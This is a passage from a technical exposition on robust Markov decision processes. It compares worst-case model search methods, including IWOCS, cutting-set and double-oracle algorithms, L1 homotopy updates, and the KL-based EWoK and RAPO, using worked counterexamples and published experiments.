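In general, a robust policy is optimal in every model that minimises the best achievable return, but other policies can be optimal there too. If such a model has only one optimal policy, that policy must be robust. Otherwise the designer has to check whether the chosen policy is robust by running one more worst-case search. For B, an accurate search finds a model with $p_B=0.2$, where the return is only 0.2, so B is not robust.

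For rectangular sets, choosing the model $P^*$ from the proof avoids the problem. $P^*$ uses the worst distribution for every state-action pair, including pairs that a robust policy never uses. In the two-action example, $P^*$ is (0.5, 0.2), and A is the only optimal action. Larger problems may still have ties under $P^*$, but each tied action is already evaluated under its worst distribution, so any policy that acts optimally under $P^*$ from every state achieves the robust value.

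With independence only between states, there may be no such model. In the coin-toss example with mixtures, only the halfway model brings the best achievable return down to 2.37. Every policy is optimal in that model, so solving it doesn't single out the robust policy, which has to randomise. Value iteration on this model would return a policy that always takes the same action, which guarantees nothing.

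### Actions that the policy never takes

The opposite ambiguity arises in the search for a fixed policy's worst model. This ambiguity causes the cycle between A and B in the two-action example, because the search may return any value of $p_B$ for the policy that always takes A.

A similar problem arises with states that the policy never reaches. In an example from Grand-Clément with $\gamma=0.9$, the policy's return is 4.5 under every model in the set, but the value of a state it never visits ranges from −4.5 to 4.5, depending on the model. For rectangular sets, solving the adversary's Bellman equation at every state resolves this by giving a model that is worst from all starting states at once, including those the policy would not otherwise reach.

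The equation weights each action's minimum by $\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero for an action that the policy never takes, so any distribution for that action satisfies the equation.

This ambiguity affects definitions as well as searches. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) uses a rectangular set that contains all next-state distributions within a fixed statistical distance of the nominal ones. Every stationary policy has a fixed worst model in this set, and the paper defines the policy's robust Q-function as its ordinary Q-function under that model. But for the policy that always takes A, this definition allows any value from 0.2 to 0.9 for action B. The value is unique if the policy takes every action with positive probability, or if the worst model must also be worst for the actions the policy doesn't take.

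A search that handles each state-action pair separately can easily meet the second condition by minimising for B as well as for A. A search that only runs the policy and records its return gets no information about B. If the policy were made to take B 1% of the time, the search would get some information about B, and the unique worst model would be (0.5, 0.2). The signal would be very weak, though, because moving $p_B$ across its whole range changes the return by only 0.007, and it takes about 5,000 rollouts (simulated episodes) to reduce the standard error of an estimated return to that size.

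## Alternating between ordinary policy training and worst-case search

The learner that cycled between A and B failed because each round of training made no use of the results of earlier rounds. Incremental Worst-Case Search (IWOCS), the algorithm of Zouitine and colleagues, keeps the optimal Q-function of every model it trains on and judges each action by the lowest of these Q-values. This breaks the cycle in the two-action example. In problems with more than one decision, IWOCS can still fail because the lowest Q-value may be higher than the return any single policy can guarantee.

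### One round of the algorithm

IWOCS starts from some model $P_0$ in the uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$. Each round, numbered $i=0,1,2,\ldots$, has six steps:

1. Solve the static MDP with model $P_i$, using any ordinary algorithm. The result is the optimal Q-function for that model, $Q_i$.
2. For every state and action, take the minimum over all the Q-functions so far, $\bar Q_i(s,a)=\min_{j\le i}Q_j(s,a)$.
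3. Form the candidate policy $\pi_i$, which takes the action with the highest $\bar Q_i(s,a)$ in each state.
4. Hold $\pi_i$ fixed and search $\mathcal{P}$ for the model that gives it the lowest return. Call this model $P_{i+1}$.
5. Compare that return with the highest value of $\bar Q_i$ in the starting state. If the two differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, stop and return $\pi_i$.
6. Otherwise add $P_{i+1}$ to the list and begin the next round, unless the number of rounds has reached its limit.

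The uncertainty set appears only in step 4. Step 1 is ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can use value iteration for small problems and a neural network for large ones. For small problems, the algorithm can store a single table of the lowest Q-values so far instead of keeping every old Q-function. It replaces an entry whenever a new Q-function has a lower value there.

The candidate policy is usually not optimal for any of the models. It comes from the table of minimums, which mixes entries from different models, and no step trains it directly. Obtaining the policy this way takes little compute, but it also causes problems.

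### The two-action example again

Suppose that IWOCS starts from the model (0.9, 0.8). With only one decision to make, an action's Q-value is just its success probability.

| Round | Model | Q-values of A and B | Stored minimums | Candidate | Lowest return found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.8) | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8 | A | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.8 | B | 0.2 |
| 2 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.2 | A | 0.5 |

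In round 0, the search correctly finds that A can fall to 0.5, and the model it returns happens to be one in which B succeeds 90% of the time. The stored minimum for B stays at 0.8, so B is the next candidate, and the search then finds that B can fall to 0.2. In round 2, the model (0.9, 0.2) alone would give A a value of 0.9 again, but the table still holds the 0.5 from round 1. A is the candidate, with a stored value of 0.5, and the search finds no model with a lower return. IWOCS stops with the robust policy and the robust value.

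If the search returned (0.5, 0.9) again, a learner without the table would switch to B, but a learner with the table would still have the 0.2 for B.

IWOCS would have skipped B and stopped a round earlier if the first search had returned any worst model with $p_B$ below 0.5, because B's entry would then have dropped below A's at once.

### Why the stored values converge

Zouitine and colleagues establish two properties of the table. Its entries never rise from one round to the next, because adding a function to a minimum cannot increase it. They also never fall below the corresponding robust values. For any stored model $P_j$,

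$$Q_j(s,a)=\max_{\pi}Q^{\pi,P_j}(s,a)\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}Q^{\pi,P}(s,a).$$

This is the earlier upper bound on the robust value, applied to each state and action. It holds for every stored model, so it also holds for the minimum over them.

Every entry in the table converges because it never rises and has a lower limit. Neither property requires the worst-case search to work, and the entries do not necessarily converge to the robust value, as a footnote in the paper states. If the search kept returning (0.9, 0.8) in the two-action example, the table would stay at 0.9 and 0.8 forever, so it would converge without reaching the robust values.

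If the set is not rectangular, the robust policy may have to randomise, but the second property compares entries one action at a time. Suppose there is one choice between two actions, and one model gives a reward of 1 only for the first action while the other gives it only for the second. Both entries fall to 0, although choosing by coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. The best entry in a state can therefore be lower than the state's robust value, and a method that always takes the action with the highest entry cannot find the randomised policy.

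*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) gives a more awkward example, in which the agent does not know which of two states it starts in. Choosing between two of its actions with equal probability guarantees a value of 0.75, but neither action is optimal from either state. A method that trained on each starting state separately and kept only the optimal policies would discard both actions.

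### The enter-or-exit problem

An example with two decisions shows how the table can converge to the wrong value. In the first state, the agent can exit, which gives a reward of 0.6 and ends the episode, or enter. Entering gives no immediate reward and leads to a second state, where the agent chooses action $a$ or $b$ and the episode ends. Only $a$ gives a reward of 1 in model $M_a$, and only $b$ does in model $M_b$. The example leaves out discounting because the episode is so short, and any discount factor above 0.6 leads to the same choices.

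| | Exit | Enter | $a$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-values in $M_a$ | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Q-values in $M_b$ | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stored minimum | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

IWOCS starts from $M_a$, where the best policy is to enter and take $a$. The search finds that this policy gets no reward in $M_b$, so IWOCS trains on $M_b$ and updates the table. Both $a$ and $b$ now have a stored value of 0, which is correct for each action on its own. But entering is still valued at 1, because in either model the agent can enter and then take the action that is rewarded there.

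The table therefore has a value of 1 for entering and 0 for every available action after entering. No single decision problem with these rewards could produce both values. The value of 1 depends on the agent knowing which model it is in by the time it has to choose, but it has no way to find out.

The candidate enters again and takes $a$ or $b$, depending on how the algorithm breaks the tie. One of the two models gives no reward for that action, so the policy guarantees 0, while exiting would have guaranteed 0.6. The search returns a model that IWOCS has already used, training reproduces a Q-function that it already has, and the table stays the same, so every later round repeats this. The value in the table is 1 but the return is 0, so the stopping test fails and the loop does not stop early. It runs until it reaches its limit on rounds.

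Whether IWOCS can recover depends on the uncertainty set. If the rewards for $a$ and $b$ vary independently, the set also contains a model $M_0$ in which neither action gives a reward. The policy that enters and takes $a$ has a return of 0 in both $M_b$ and $M_0$, so an exact search may return either. If it returns $M_0$, the stored value of entering falls to 0. The next candidate policy then exits, gets a return of 0.6 in every model, and passes the stopping test. If the search keeps returning $M_b$, the failure continues, even though $M_b$ is a correct worst case for that policy.

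Breaking the tie at random would help here. A policy that enters and tosses a coin between $a$ and $b$ still earns 0.5 in $M_a$ and in $M_b$, so $M_0$ becomes its only worst model and an accurate search must return it. But if the set contains only $M_a$ and $M_b$, there is no $M_0$ to find, so IWOCS never exits, regardless of how it breaks ties or how good its search is.

This example contradicts a claim by Zouitine and colleagues that the stored minimum equals the static robust value over the finite set of models found so far. For the set $\{M_a,M_b\}$, the stored value at the start is 1 and the static robust value is 0.6. The claim holds only if the maximum and minimum can be swapped for the stored models. The saddle-point theorem permits this if the set is rectangular and closed, but a small set of models found by a search is hardly ever rectangular, even when the set they came from is.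 In their conclusion, they treat the use of the separate Q-functions as a surrogate as an open question, which is easier to defend.

The smallest rectangular set that contains $M_a$ and $M_b$ has four models, including $M_0$. By the end of its second round, IWOCS has encountered every payoff that makes up $M_0$, but it never combines them.

### A gridworld test and a count of operations

Zouitine and colleagues tested the tabular version on windy walk, a gridworld in which an agent crosses a small map of squares while wind interferes with its moves. The strength of the wind is uncertain and has 25 possible values. IWOCS found the worst of them after two iterations.

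This is an encouraging but easy test of the loop. With 25 models, the worst-case search can evaluate the candidate policy on all of them, so there is no search error. Where a stronger wind is worse on every route, all policies have the same worst model, so training on that model solves the robust problem and the table of minimums adds little. The enter-or-exit problem is smaller than any gridworld but harder for IWOCS, because a different action is good in each of its two models.

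They also compared the computational complexity of IWOCS with that of robust value iteration, with caveats. A rough count suggests why the caveats are needed. Suppose there are $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ models. A sweep of robust value iteration tries all $K$ distributions for every state-action pair and sums over the next states, which takes about $S^2AK$ operations. In IWOCS, a training sweep on one model takes $S^2A$. Evaluating the candidate on all $K$ models takes $S^2K$ per sweep, because the policy fixes the action in each state. If both methods need about the same number of sweeps, one round of IWOCS takes $A+K$ operations for every $AK$ in robust value iteration.

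With four actions and 25 models, that is 29 for one round of IWOCS against 100 for solving the robust problem directly. Two rounds would take 58, three would take 87, and four would take 116, which is more than the direct solution. In general the break-even point is $AK/(A+K)$ rounds, which is always less than the number of actions. So on small grids IWOCS takes less computation only if it finishes in very few rounds, and nobody knows beforehand how many it will need.

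The discount factor does not change this ratio much. Grand-Clément notes that the computation required by most algorithms for discounted MDPs scales with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so going from $\gamma=0.99$ to $0.999$ makes both methods need roughly ten times as much. The uncertainty set affects the ratio more. If the set consists of intervals around estimated probabilities, robust value iteration can find each minimum without listing any models, and the count above overstates the computation it needs. If the set is coupled, as it is for the wind, robust value iteration solves the problem for the larger rectangular set.

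The better argument for IWOCS is that it can use training algorithms designed for problems far too large to store in a table, where robust value iteration cannot be used. The operation count does not cover such problems.

### Solving for all the stored models together

The error in the enter-or-exit problem comes from optimising for each stored model separately. Cutting-set methods, an older family of algorithms, optimise for all the stored models at once. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles* (Mutapcic and Boyd, 2009) describes such a method for engineering designs with uncertain parameters. The method keeps a growing list of scenarios. In each round, it first finds the design that does best in its own worst scenario on the list. A worst-case search, which the paper calls a "pessimizing oracle", then looks for a scenario outside the list that is worse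 for this design, and adds it.

Written for transition models, the optimisation in each round is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{j\le i}\;R(\pi,P_j).$$

IWOCS can use a different policy for each $P_j$ before taking the minimum, whereas here one policy must be used for all of them. For $M_a$ and $M_b$, the solution is to exit. Exiting earns 0.6 under every model, so the method stops.

This change also prevents the loop from getting stuck. The candidate is the best policy for the stored models, so its lowest return among them is their robust value, which is at least the robust value of the full set. If an exact search returns a stored model, no model in the full set gives the candidate a lower return, so the candidate is robust. Otherwise, the search adds a new model to the list. If the uncertainty set is finite, the loop must therefore end with a robust policy.

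Mutapcic and Boyd prove a similar result for infinite sets. Suppose the search finds a scenario in which the current design violates a requirement by more than the tolerance $V$. Every later design must satisfy the requirement in that scenario. If the amount of violation changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance between designs, every later design must be more than $V/G$ away from the current one. Only finitely many points with that spacing fit into a bounded region, so the method has to stop. The resulting bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of design variables, but they found that the method needs far fewer rounds in practice.

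The cutting-set method was tested on an array of 40 antennas whose positions are slightly uncertain. A design optimised for the nominal positions reduces the gain on unwanted signals to 0.0026, but this performance is extremely sensitive to small shifts in position. The cutting-set method found a design that keeps this gain at or below 0.212 for all the allowed positions. It took 20 rounds, though the design was already very good after 10.

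Repeated optimisation need not take much computation either, provided that each round starts from the previous solution. In a test problem with 50 variables, 20 rounds took 622 steps of the numerical solver when each started afresh and 124 when each continued from the last. The nominal problem, which ignores the uncertainty, took 32. With continued rounds, the optimisation part of the robust problem therefore took about four times as many steps as the nominal problem, not counting the worst-case searches.

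### What joint solving costs in an MDP

The convergence proof does not need the problem to be convex, but the optimisation step needs convexity to stay tractable. The problem is generally not convex when an MDP has several possible transition models. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard with only two models. The result covers deterministic and randomised policies that may depend on the current state and time step but not on earlier history. Evaluating a given policy on the two models is easy, since it only requires solving two systems of linear equations. All the difficulty is in policy optimisation, for which IWOCS uses an ordinary algorithm.

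The proof for deterministic policies starts with a list of whole numbers, such as 3, 5, 6 and 8. At step $t$, the agent chooses between two actions. In the first model, the first action incurs a penalty equal to the $t$-th number and the second incurs none. In the second model, the penalties are swapped. A policy thus divides the list into two piles, and its total penalty in each model is the sum of one pile. The worst-case penalty can be as low as half the sum of the list exactly when the list splits into two piles with equal sums, as it does here with 3 and 8 against 5 and 6. Deciding whether a long list of large numbers can be split this way is NP-complete.

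IWOCS runs quickly on this problem but does not solve it, because the overoptimism of the enter-or-exit problem can build up over an episode. Suppose the list consists of ten ones. An agent that knows the model incurs no cost, since it can always take the zero-cost action. Once both models are in the table, each action appears to cost 1 at every step, and everything after the current step appears to cost 0. The table therefore gives a cost of 1 for the whole episode. The true robust cost is 5, which a policy achieves by taking each action five times. If the algorithm breaks every tie in favour of the first action, the candidate policy has a cost of 10 in the first model.

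The obvious response is to optimise approximately, as *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) does. It searches a large finite set for the models on which the current policy does worst, then optimises the policy on those. The policy has a limited memory, so it can use some of what it has observed. The paper's motivation is similar to the examples above. When an obstacle can be in three positions, the best policy for any one of them does not solve the task for all three. But Li shows that even with two models, the worst-case cost can have local minima that are not global. A gradient method can stop at one of these, although the same kind of method is guaranteed to reach the best policy for a single known model. Li's examples concern policies without memory, so the effect on a policy with memory is less clear.

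An algorithm can avoid the hardness when the set is rectangular. Since the adversary may combine choices freely, the algorithm can take the next-state distributions from all the stored models and run robust value iteration on every combination of them. In the enter-or-exit problem with independent payoffs, combining $M_a$ and $M_b$ gives a payoff of zero for both $a$ and $b$, so entering is worth 0 and the agent exits, even if the search never returns $M_0$. With $k$ stored models, each sweep compares up to $k$ distributions for every state-action pair. The training step becomes a small robust problem instead of an ordinary one, so standard software needs changes. For a coupled set, this method would be too pessimistic.

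### Training against a mixture of models

Double-oracle methods let the adversary randomise in order to keep an ordinary training algorithm. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) develops one for a robot that has to cross a hall without being seen. The adversary places sensors that the robot cannot detect. A sensor adds a cost to every square it observes, but does not affect how the robot moves.

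The method keeps a list of policies and a list of sensor placements. In each round, it solves the game restricted to these lists, which gives a probability mixture over the policies and another over the placements. One oracle then computes the best policy against the mixture of placements, the other finds the worst placement for the mixture of policies, and the method adds both results to the lists. The oracles also provide upper and lower bounds on the value of the full game, so the method can stop once these are close enough. Because there are finitely many deterministic policies and placements, it always reaches an equilibrium.

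The method never had to add most policies and placements to its lists. On a grid of 54 by 45 squares with 32 possible placements, it took 15 rounds and 1.9 seconds, compared with 56.8 seconds for solving the whole game as one linear program. On a larger grid with 92 placements, it took 18.3 seconds, compared with nearly two and a half hours for the linear program, although McMahan and colleagues say that a shortage of computer memory partly explains the gap.

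The policy oracle can be an ordinary planning algorithm because the costs can be averaged. If the adversary uses two placements with equal probability, the robot's expected cost on each square is the average of the two costs, so the robot can plan in a single static MDP with these average costs. Averaging also happens to work in the enter-or-exit problem, where each state occurs at most once. Mixing $M_a$ and $M_b$ equally makes $a$ and $b$ worth 0.5 each, so the best response is to exit.

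Transition models do not generally average in this way. In Grand-Clément's two-state example, where staying in the same state earns a reward of 1, suppose the process starts in the first state and $\gamma=0.9$. The model that always leads to the first state gives a return of 10, and the model that always leads to the second gives 9. Drawing one of them with equal probability and keeping it for the whole episode gives an average return of 9.5. But if their transition probabilities are averaged, the process stays in the same state only half the time, and the return is 5. A static adversary who randomises draws one model and keeps it, so the policy oracle has to maximise the average of the models' returns.

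That is no longer an ordinary MDP, and it is harder to solve, because the agent cannot tell from the current state which model it is in. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (2022) shows that finding one policy with the highest average reward over several equally likely MDPs is NP-hard for episodes of three or more steps, as is guaranteeing more than about seven-eighths of the best possible average.

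A smaller problem is that the agent may have to remember which policy it drew from the mixture. With a single transition model, it doesn't need to, because drawing one of several policies at the start of an episode is equivalent to following one stationary policy that randomises in each state. But when there are several models, how often each policy visits each state depends on the model, so there may be no stationary policy that matches the mixture in all of them.

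A designer can still run a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on the mixture by drawing a model at the start of every episode. This is domain randomisation over a short list of models, with probabilities that come from the game instead of the designer. The probabilities stay fixed during the training run, but value iteration is not guaranteed to find the best policy, as it is for a static MDP, because the agent is not told which model was drawn.

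## Finding the worst model when uncertainties are independent

IWOCS and the cutting-set method both need a reliable search for the worst-case model, which is possible when the uncertainty set is rectangular. For a fixed policy, the search then splits into one small problem for each state-action pair. The solutions together form the worst model, and the search cannot get stuck at a local minimum.

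### One small problem per state-action pair

Minimising the return over whole models at once is hard, but the problem becomes much simpler if the search also holds fixed an estimate $v$ of what each next state is worth. For one state-action pair, it then only has to solve the minimisation from the robust Bellman equation:

$$\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,v(s')\big].$$

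The sum is linear in $p$, so if $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum. The problem is also small. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it has 1,000 probabilities, compared with ten million in the whole model.

The estimate $v$ is wrong at first, so the search repeats the minimisations. After each sweep, it sets each state's value to the average of its actions' minima, weighted by how often the policy takes each action. This is value iteration on the adversary's decision process, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Once the values converge, the minimising distributions form a worst model for the policy.

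The worst model often settles long before the values do. In the earlier example of the machine that can break down, if the search starts with all values at 0, the first sweep gives 1 for a working machine and 0 for a broken one. From the second sweep on, the working state is worth more, so each minimisation gives the highest breakdown probability and the lowest repair probability. The values still take dozens of sweeps to approach 6.30 and 4.93. It is therefore often faster to compute the policy's exact value under the current model, update the model, and repeat.

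*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2021) builds a complete algorithm around this search. The algorithm holds a policy fixed, runs any standard MDP algorithm on the adversary's decision process until the values are accurate enough, and then improves the policy. The improvement step uses the robust Bellman equation to compare actions under their worst distributions. Ho and colleagues warn that some variants with an ordinary improvement step, which responds only to the model just found, never reach the robust policy. The learner that switched forever between A and B failed for the same reason.

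### Moving probability from good states to bad ones

The difficulty of each small problem depends on the shape of $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. A popular choice is an L1 set, which contains every distribution whose L1 distance from the nominal distribution is at most a given radius. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

Suppose an action leads to three possible next states with nominal probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The states are worth 10, 5 and 0, and the reward is the same for all three, so only these values matter. The nominal expectation is 6.5. If the radius is 0.4, the adversary can move up to 0.2 of probability, because it must take from one state what it adds to another, and both changes count towards the distance. It lowers the expectation most by moving the 0.2 from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become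 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the expectation falls to 4.5.

The same reasoning gives the answer for every radius. As the radius grows from zero, the best state loses probability to the worst one, and the expectation falls by 5 per unit of radius. At a radius of 1, the best state has no probability left. The middle state then loses probability to the worst one, and the expectation falls by 2.5 per unit until the radius reaches 1.6, where the process is certain to reach the worst state. A method that follows the solution as a constraint loosens is called a homotopy method, and Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) developed one for this problem in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*. They call the state that loses probability the donor and the state that gains it the receiver.

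The method also handles weighted L1 distances, in which a change in one state's probability can count for more than the same change in another's. A designer can use this when the data determine some transitions more precisely than others. If the worst state in the example has weight 4 and the other two have weight 1, each unit of probability moved from the best state to the worst uses 5 units of radius, so the expectation falls by only 2 per unit of radius. Moving probability from the best state to the middle one lowers the expectation by 2.5 per unit of radius, so the middle state is the receiver at first. Once the best state has no probability left, the middle state becomes a donor and its probability moves to the worst state.

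Without this method, a designer would solve each minimisation with a general linear-programming solver. Ho and colleagues put the worst-case running time of such a solver at the order of $S^{4.5}$ for $S$ states, compared with $S\log S$ for the homotopy method with equal weights. Doubling the number of states could thus multiply the general solver's running time by about 23, but the homotopy method's by only slightly more than two.

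On random problems and inventory problems with 50 to 400 states, Ho and colleagues found their method about 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, for plain L1 distances and about 100 times faster for weighted ones. This advantage hardly grew with the number of states, so the theoretical figure is a poor guide to Gurobi's performance on problems of this size.

A constant-factor speedup of 1,000 is still valuable because robust value iteration repeats the minimisation so often. The example with 1,000 states, 10 actions and $\gamma=0.99$ needed almost 6.9 million minimisations. A general solver that took a millisecond for each would need nearly two hours in total, while a method 1,000 times faster would need about seven seconds.

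### Exponential reweighting in a KL set

The homotopy method needs a list of all possible next states with their probabilities. A robot simulator with continuous positions and velocities has no such list, but it can sample next states. Kullback-Leibler (KL) sets suit such a simulator because their worst distribution is a reweighted version of the nominal one.

The KL divergence of a distribution $p$ from the nominal distribution $\bar p$ is $\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')}$, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. A KL set with radius $\beta$ contains every $p$ whose divergence is at most $\beta$. Finding its worst member means minimising the expected next-state value $\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')$ under this limit, while keeping the probabilities' sum at 1. With a multiplier $\tau$ for the limit and $\mu$ for the sum, the derivative with respect to each $p(s')$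 must be zero:

$$v(s')+\tau\Big(\ln\frac{p(s')}{\bar p(s')}+1\Big)+\mu=0.$$

Solving for $p(s')$ and writing $c$ for $-\mu-\tau$ gives

$$p(s')=\bar p(s')\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{v(s')-c}{\tau}\Big).$$

Next states worth less than the threshold $c$ become more likely than in the nominal model, and those worth more become less likely. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities respond to value. They stay close to nominal when $\tau$ is high and concentrate on the worst states when it is low. The probabilities must sum to 1 and the divergence must equal $\beta$, which together determine $c$ and $\tau$. Since the divergence rises as $\tau$ falls, a program can find $\tau$ by bisection.

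In the three-state example, a temperature of 10 corresponds to a radius of about 0.084 and a threshold of 5.69:

| Distribution | Value 10 | Value 5 | Value 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.5 |
| Worst in the L1 set, radius 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| Worst in the KL set, radius 0.084 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 | 4.86 |

The KL adversary also raises the probability of the middle state, which is worth less than the threshold. The L1 adversary leaves it alone.

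The exponential formula multiplies nominal probabilities, so a transition with zero nominal probability keeps zero probability. If the nominal simulator is deterministic, the KL set contains only the nominal model, however large the radius. A KL set can therefore represent a heavier robot than expected only if the nominal model is random enough to produce that robot's movements.

### EWoK: resampling the simulator's next states

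Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, turn this formula into a method called EWoK, short for "estimating the worst kernel". It works as a layer between the simulator and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The policy chooses an action in the current state.
2. The simulator draws $N$ next states from the nominal model, all starting from the same state and action.
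3. EWoK looks up the current value estimate of each draw and picks one at random, with probability proportional to $e^{-v(s')/\tau}$.
4. The chosen state becomes the next state of the episode, and the transition goes into the training data.
5. The ordinary algorithm updates the policy and the value estimate from these data.

Suppose that ten draws in the three-state example give the state worth 10 five times, the state worth 5 three times and the state worth 0 twice. At $\tau=10$, EWoK picks one of the two draws worth 0 with probability 0.353, as in the table. The published algorithm also subtracts the average value of the draws from each value, as a stand-in for the threshold. This doesn't change the probabilities, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

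EWoK applies the same rule to every action the agent tries, including exploratory ones. In the example with actions A and B, it would make both look worse, so the agent would not switch to B merely because the adversary had left B unchanged.

Wang and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the search converges. The policy $\pi$ stays fixed. In each round, the method computes the policy's exact value under the current model, then builds the next model from these values with the exponential formula, choosing the temperature and threshold that match the radius. If $P_0$ is the nominal model and $P_n$ the model after $n$ rounds, then

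$$\max_s\big|v^{\pi,P_n}(s)-v^{\pi}_{\min}(s)\big|\;\le\;\gamma^n\,\max_s\big|v^{\pi,P_0}(s)-v^{\pi}_{\min}(s)\big|,$$

where $v^{\pi}_{\min}$ is the policy's value under its worst model. At $\gamma=0.8$, 31 rounds are enough to reduce the error to a thousandth. The values also fall or stay the same from one round to the next, so stopping early leaves a model that is too mild, never one that is worse than the set allows.

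### What the practical version approximates

The algorithm in the numbered steps departs from these conditions in several ways. It uses one constant temperature, although the correct temperature differs between state-action pairs. In the three-state example, $\tau=10$ gives a radius of 0.084. If the next states had values of 1, 0.5 and 0, the same temperature would give a radius below 0.001. EWoK therefore allows large deviations from the nominal model where next-state values differ a lot and hardly any where they are similar.

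With a constant temperature, raising the value of a next state can lower the reweighted expectation. Suppose two next states are equally likely and worth 0 and 2. At $\tau=1$, the reweighted expectation is 0.24. If the better state's value rises to 3, its weight shrinks so much that the expectation falls to 0.14. With a fixed uncertainty set, raising a value never lowers the minimum. The convergence proof assumes a fixed radius, so it does not cover a constant temperature.

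The finite number of draws also limits how bad the simulated model can get. EWoK can make an event with nominal probability $q$ happen only if it appears among the $N$ draws, which has probability $1-(1-q)^N$. This limit matters in Cliff Walking, a gridworld that Wang and colleagues used as a first test, where the agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. An agent walking along the edge slips off with nominal probability 0.04 per step. The test's KL radius of 0.4 allows an adversary to raise this probability to about 0.31, but EWoK drew only five next states per step, so it could not raise it above about 0.18 at any temperature.

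Even with the weaker adversary, EWoK running on top of ordinary Q-learning learned to stay away from the edge, whereas the optimal policy for the nominal model walks along it. The learned policy closely resembled the robust policy that Wang and colleagues had computed with full knowledge of the model. A rarer disaster would be harder to account for, because an event of probability 0.001 appears among the ten draws in only about 1% of steps.

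Finally, EWoK separates the two optimisations in code but still runs them at the same time. The policy-training algorithm needs no changes and only has to share its value estimate. However, the policy and the value estimate both change during training, and every update to the value estimate changes which next states EWoK favours. The policy therefore trains on a model that keeps changing in response to it.

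Stored data make this worse. In the experiments with SAC and TD3, two standard algorithms for continuous control, the memory held a million transitions and training lasted a million steps, so transitions that EWoK had chosen with an almost untrained value function could stay in use until the end. M2TD3 avoids this problem by storing the simulator's parameters with each transition, but EWoK does not record which model produced each one.

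A designer could separate the worst-case search from policy training in time by freezing the value function used for resampling. The resampled simulator would be a static MDP, and the policy could train on it for as long as necessary. Between training runs, the designer would hold the policy fixed and repeat the updates from the convergence theorem. Wang and colleagues did not test this version. It would take several training runs instead of one and still need some protection against cycling between policies.

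### EWoK on Cartpole and Walker

The larger experiments used Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, and Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that must stand, walk or run. Both simulators are normally deterministic, so Wang and colleagues added random noise to the cart's position and to Walker's actions. They trained each policy with this noise at its nominal level, then tested it with different noise or different physical parameters. EWoK drew 15 next states per step on Cartpole and 10 on Walker.

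The Cartpole experiments varied the noise, cart mass, pole mass, pole length and gravity. EWoK did better than both the ordinary algorithm and domain randomisation away from the nominal settings. Domain randomisation had an advantage in this comparison because it trained a separate policy for each parameter and varied that parameter during training, whereas EWoK trained one policy with the physical parameters fixed.

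On Walker, EWoK generally lost less performance than the ordinary algorithm as the noise or the robot's body changed. The joint damping tests used values up to 100 times the nominal one. But in the running task, EWoK earned less reward than the ordinary algorithm under nominal conditions.

These results are encouraging because changing the pole length or joint damping is a coupled change, which the KL theory does not cover. However, the tests change one parameter at a time and do not search for the worst combination. Wang and colleagues also summarise each setting by averaging the middle half of the results, which leaves out the worst training runs. They did not compare EWoK with RARL or any other joint-training method, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether EWoK is more stable.

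They also varied the temperature and the number of draws on Walker. Lower temperatures improved performance under perturbed conditions, though they warn that too low a temperature makes the policy overly cautious. Very few draws brought little benefit, but adding more did not always help. One possible reason is that a larger set of draws is more likely to include a very bad next state, which makes the simulated model harsher even at the same temperature.

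The extra draws lengthened training by only about an hour, from five hours to six with SAC and from six to seven with TD3. The more serious restriction is that EWoK needs a simulator that can return to the same state and sample from it repeatedly. A physical robot cannot do this, and with a slow simulator the repeated sampling would take a long time. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing the next states from a learned model instead, but that model's errors would then also affect the worst case.

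### RAPO: a temperature for each state and action

Robust adversarial policy optimisation (RAPO), the algorithm of Kim and Sreenath, also uses KL sets but lets the temperature vary between state-action pairs. It computes the worst expected value directly, from an equivalent formula with a single unknown:

$$\min_{p}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')=\max_{\tau>0}\Big\{-\tau\ln\sum_{s'}\bar p(s')\,e^{-v(s')/\tau}-\tau\beta\Big\}.$$

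In the three-state example with radius 0.084, the maximum is 4.86, at $\tau=10$, as in the table. Any other temperature gives a lower number, so a mistake in the temperature can only make the estimate too pessimistic. Lowering the temperature to about 9 changes the result by less than 0.01, while halving it gives 4.45. Kim and Sreenath prove that the error in the estimate grows with the square of the error in the temperature. Estimating the sum from a few draws, however, makes the result too high on average.

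RAPO trains a neural network, AdvNet, to predict the temperature from the state and, optionally, the action. Kim and Sreenath introduced it because they considered solving for the temperature at every step too slow. But their pseudocode still uses an interval-halving search to adjust the predictions to fit the radius, so it is unclear how much computation the network saves.

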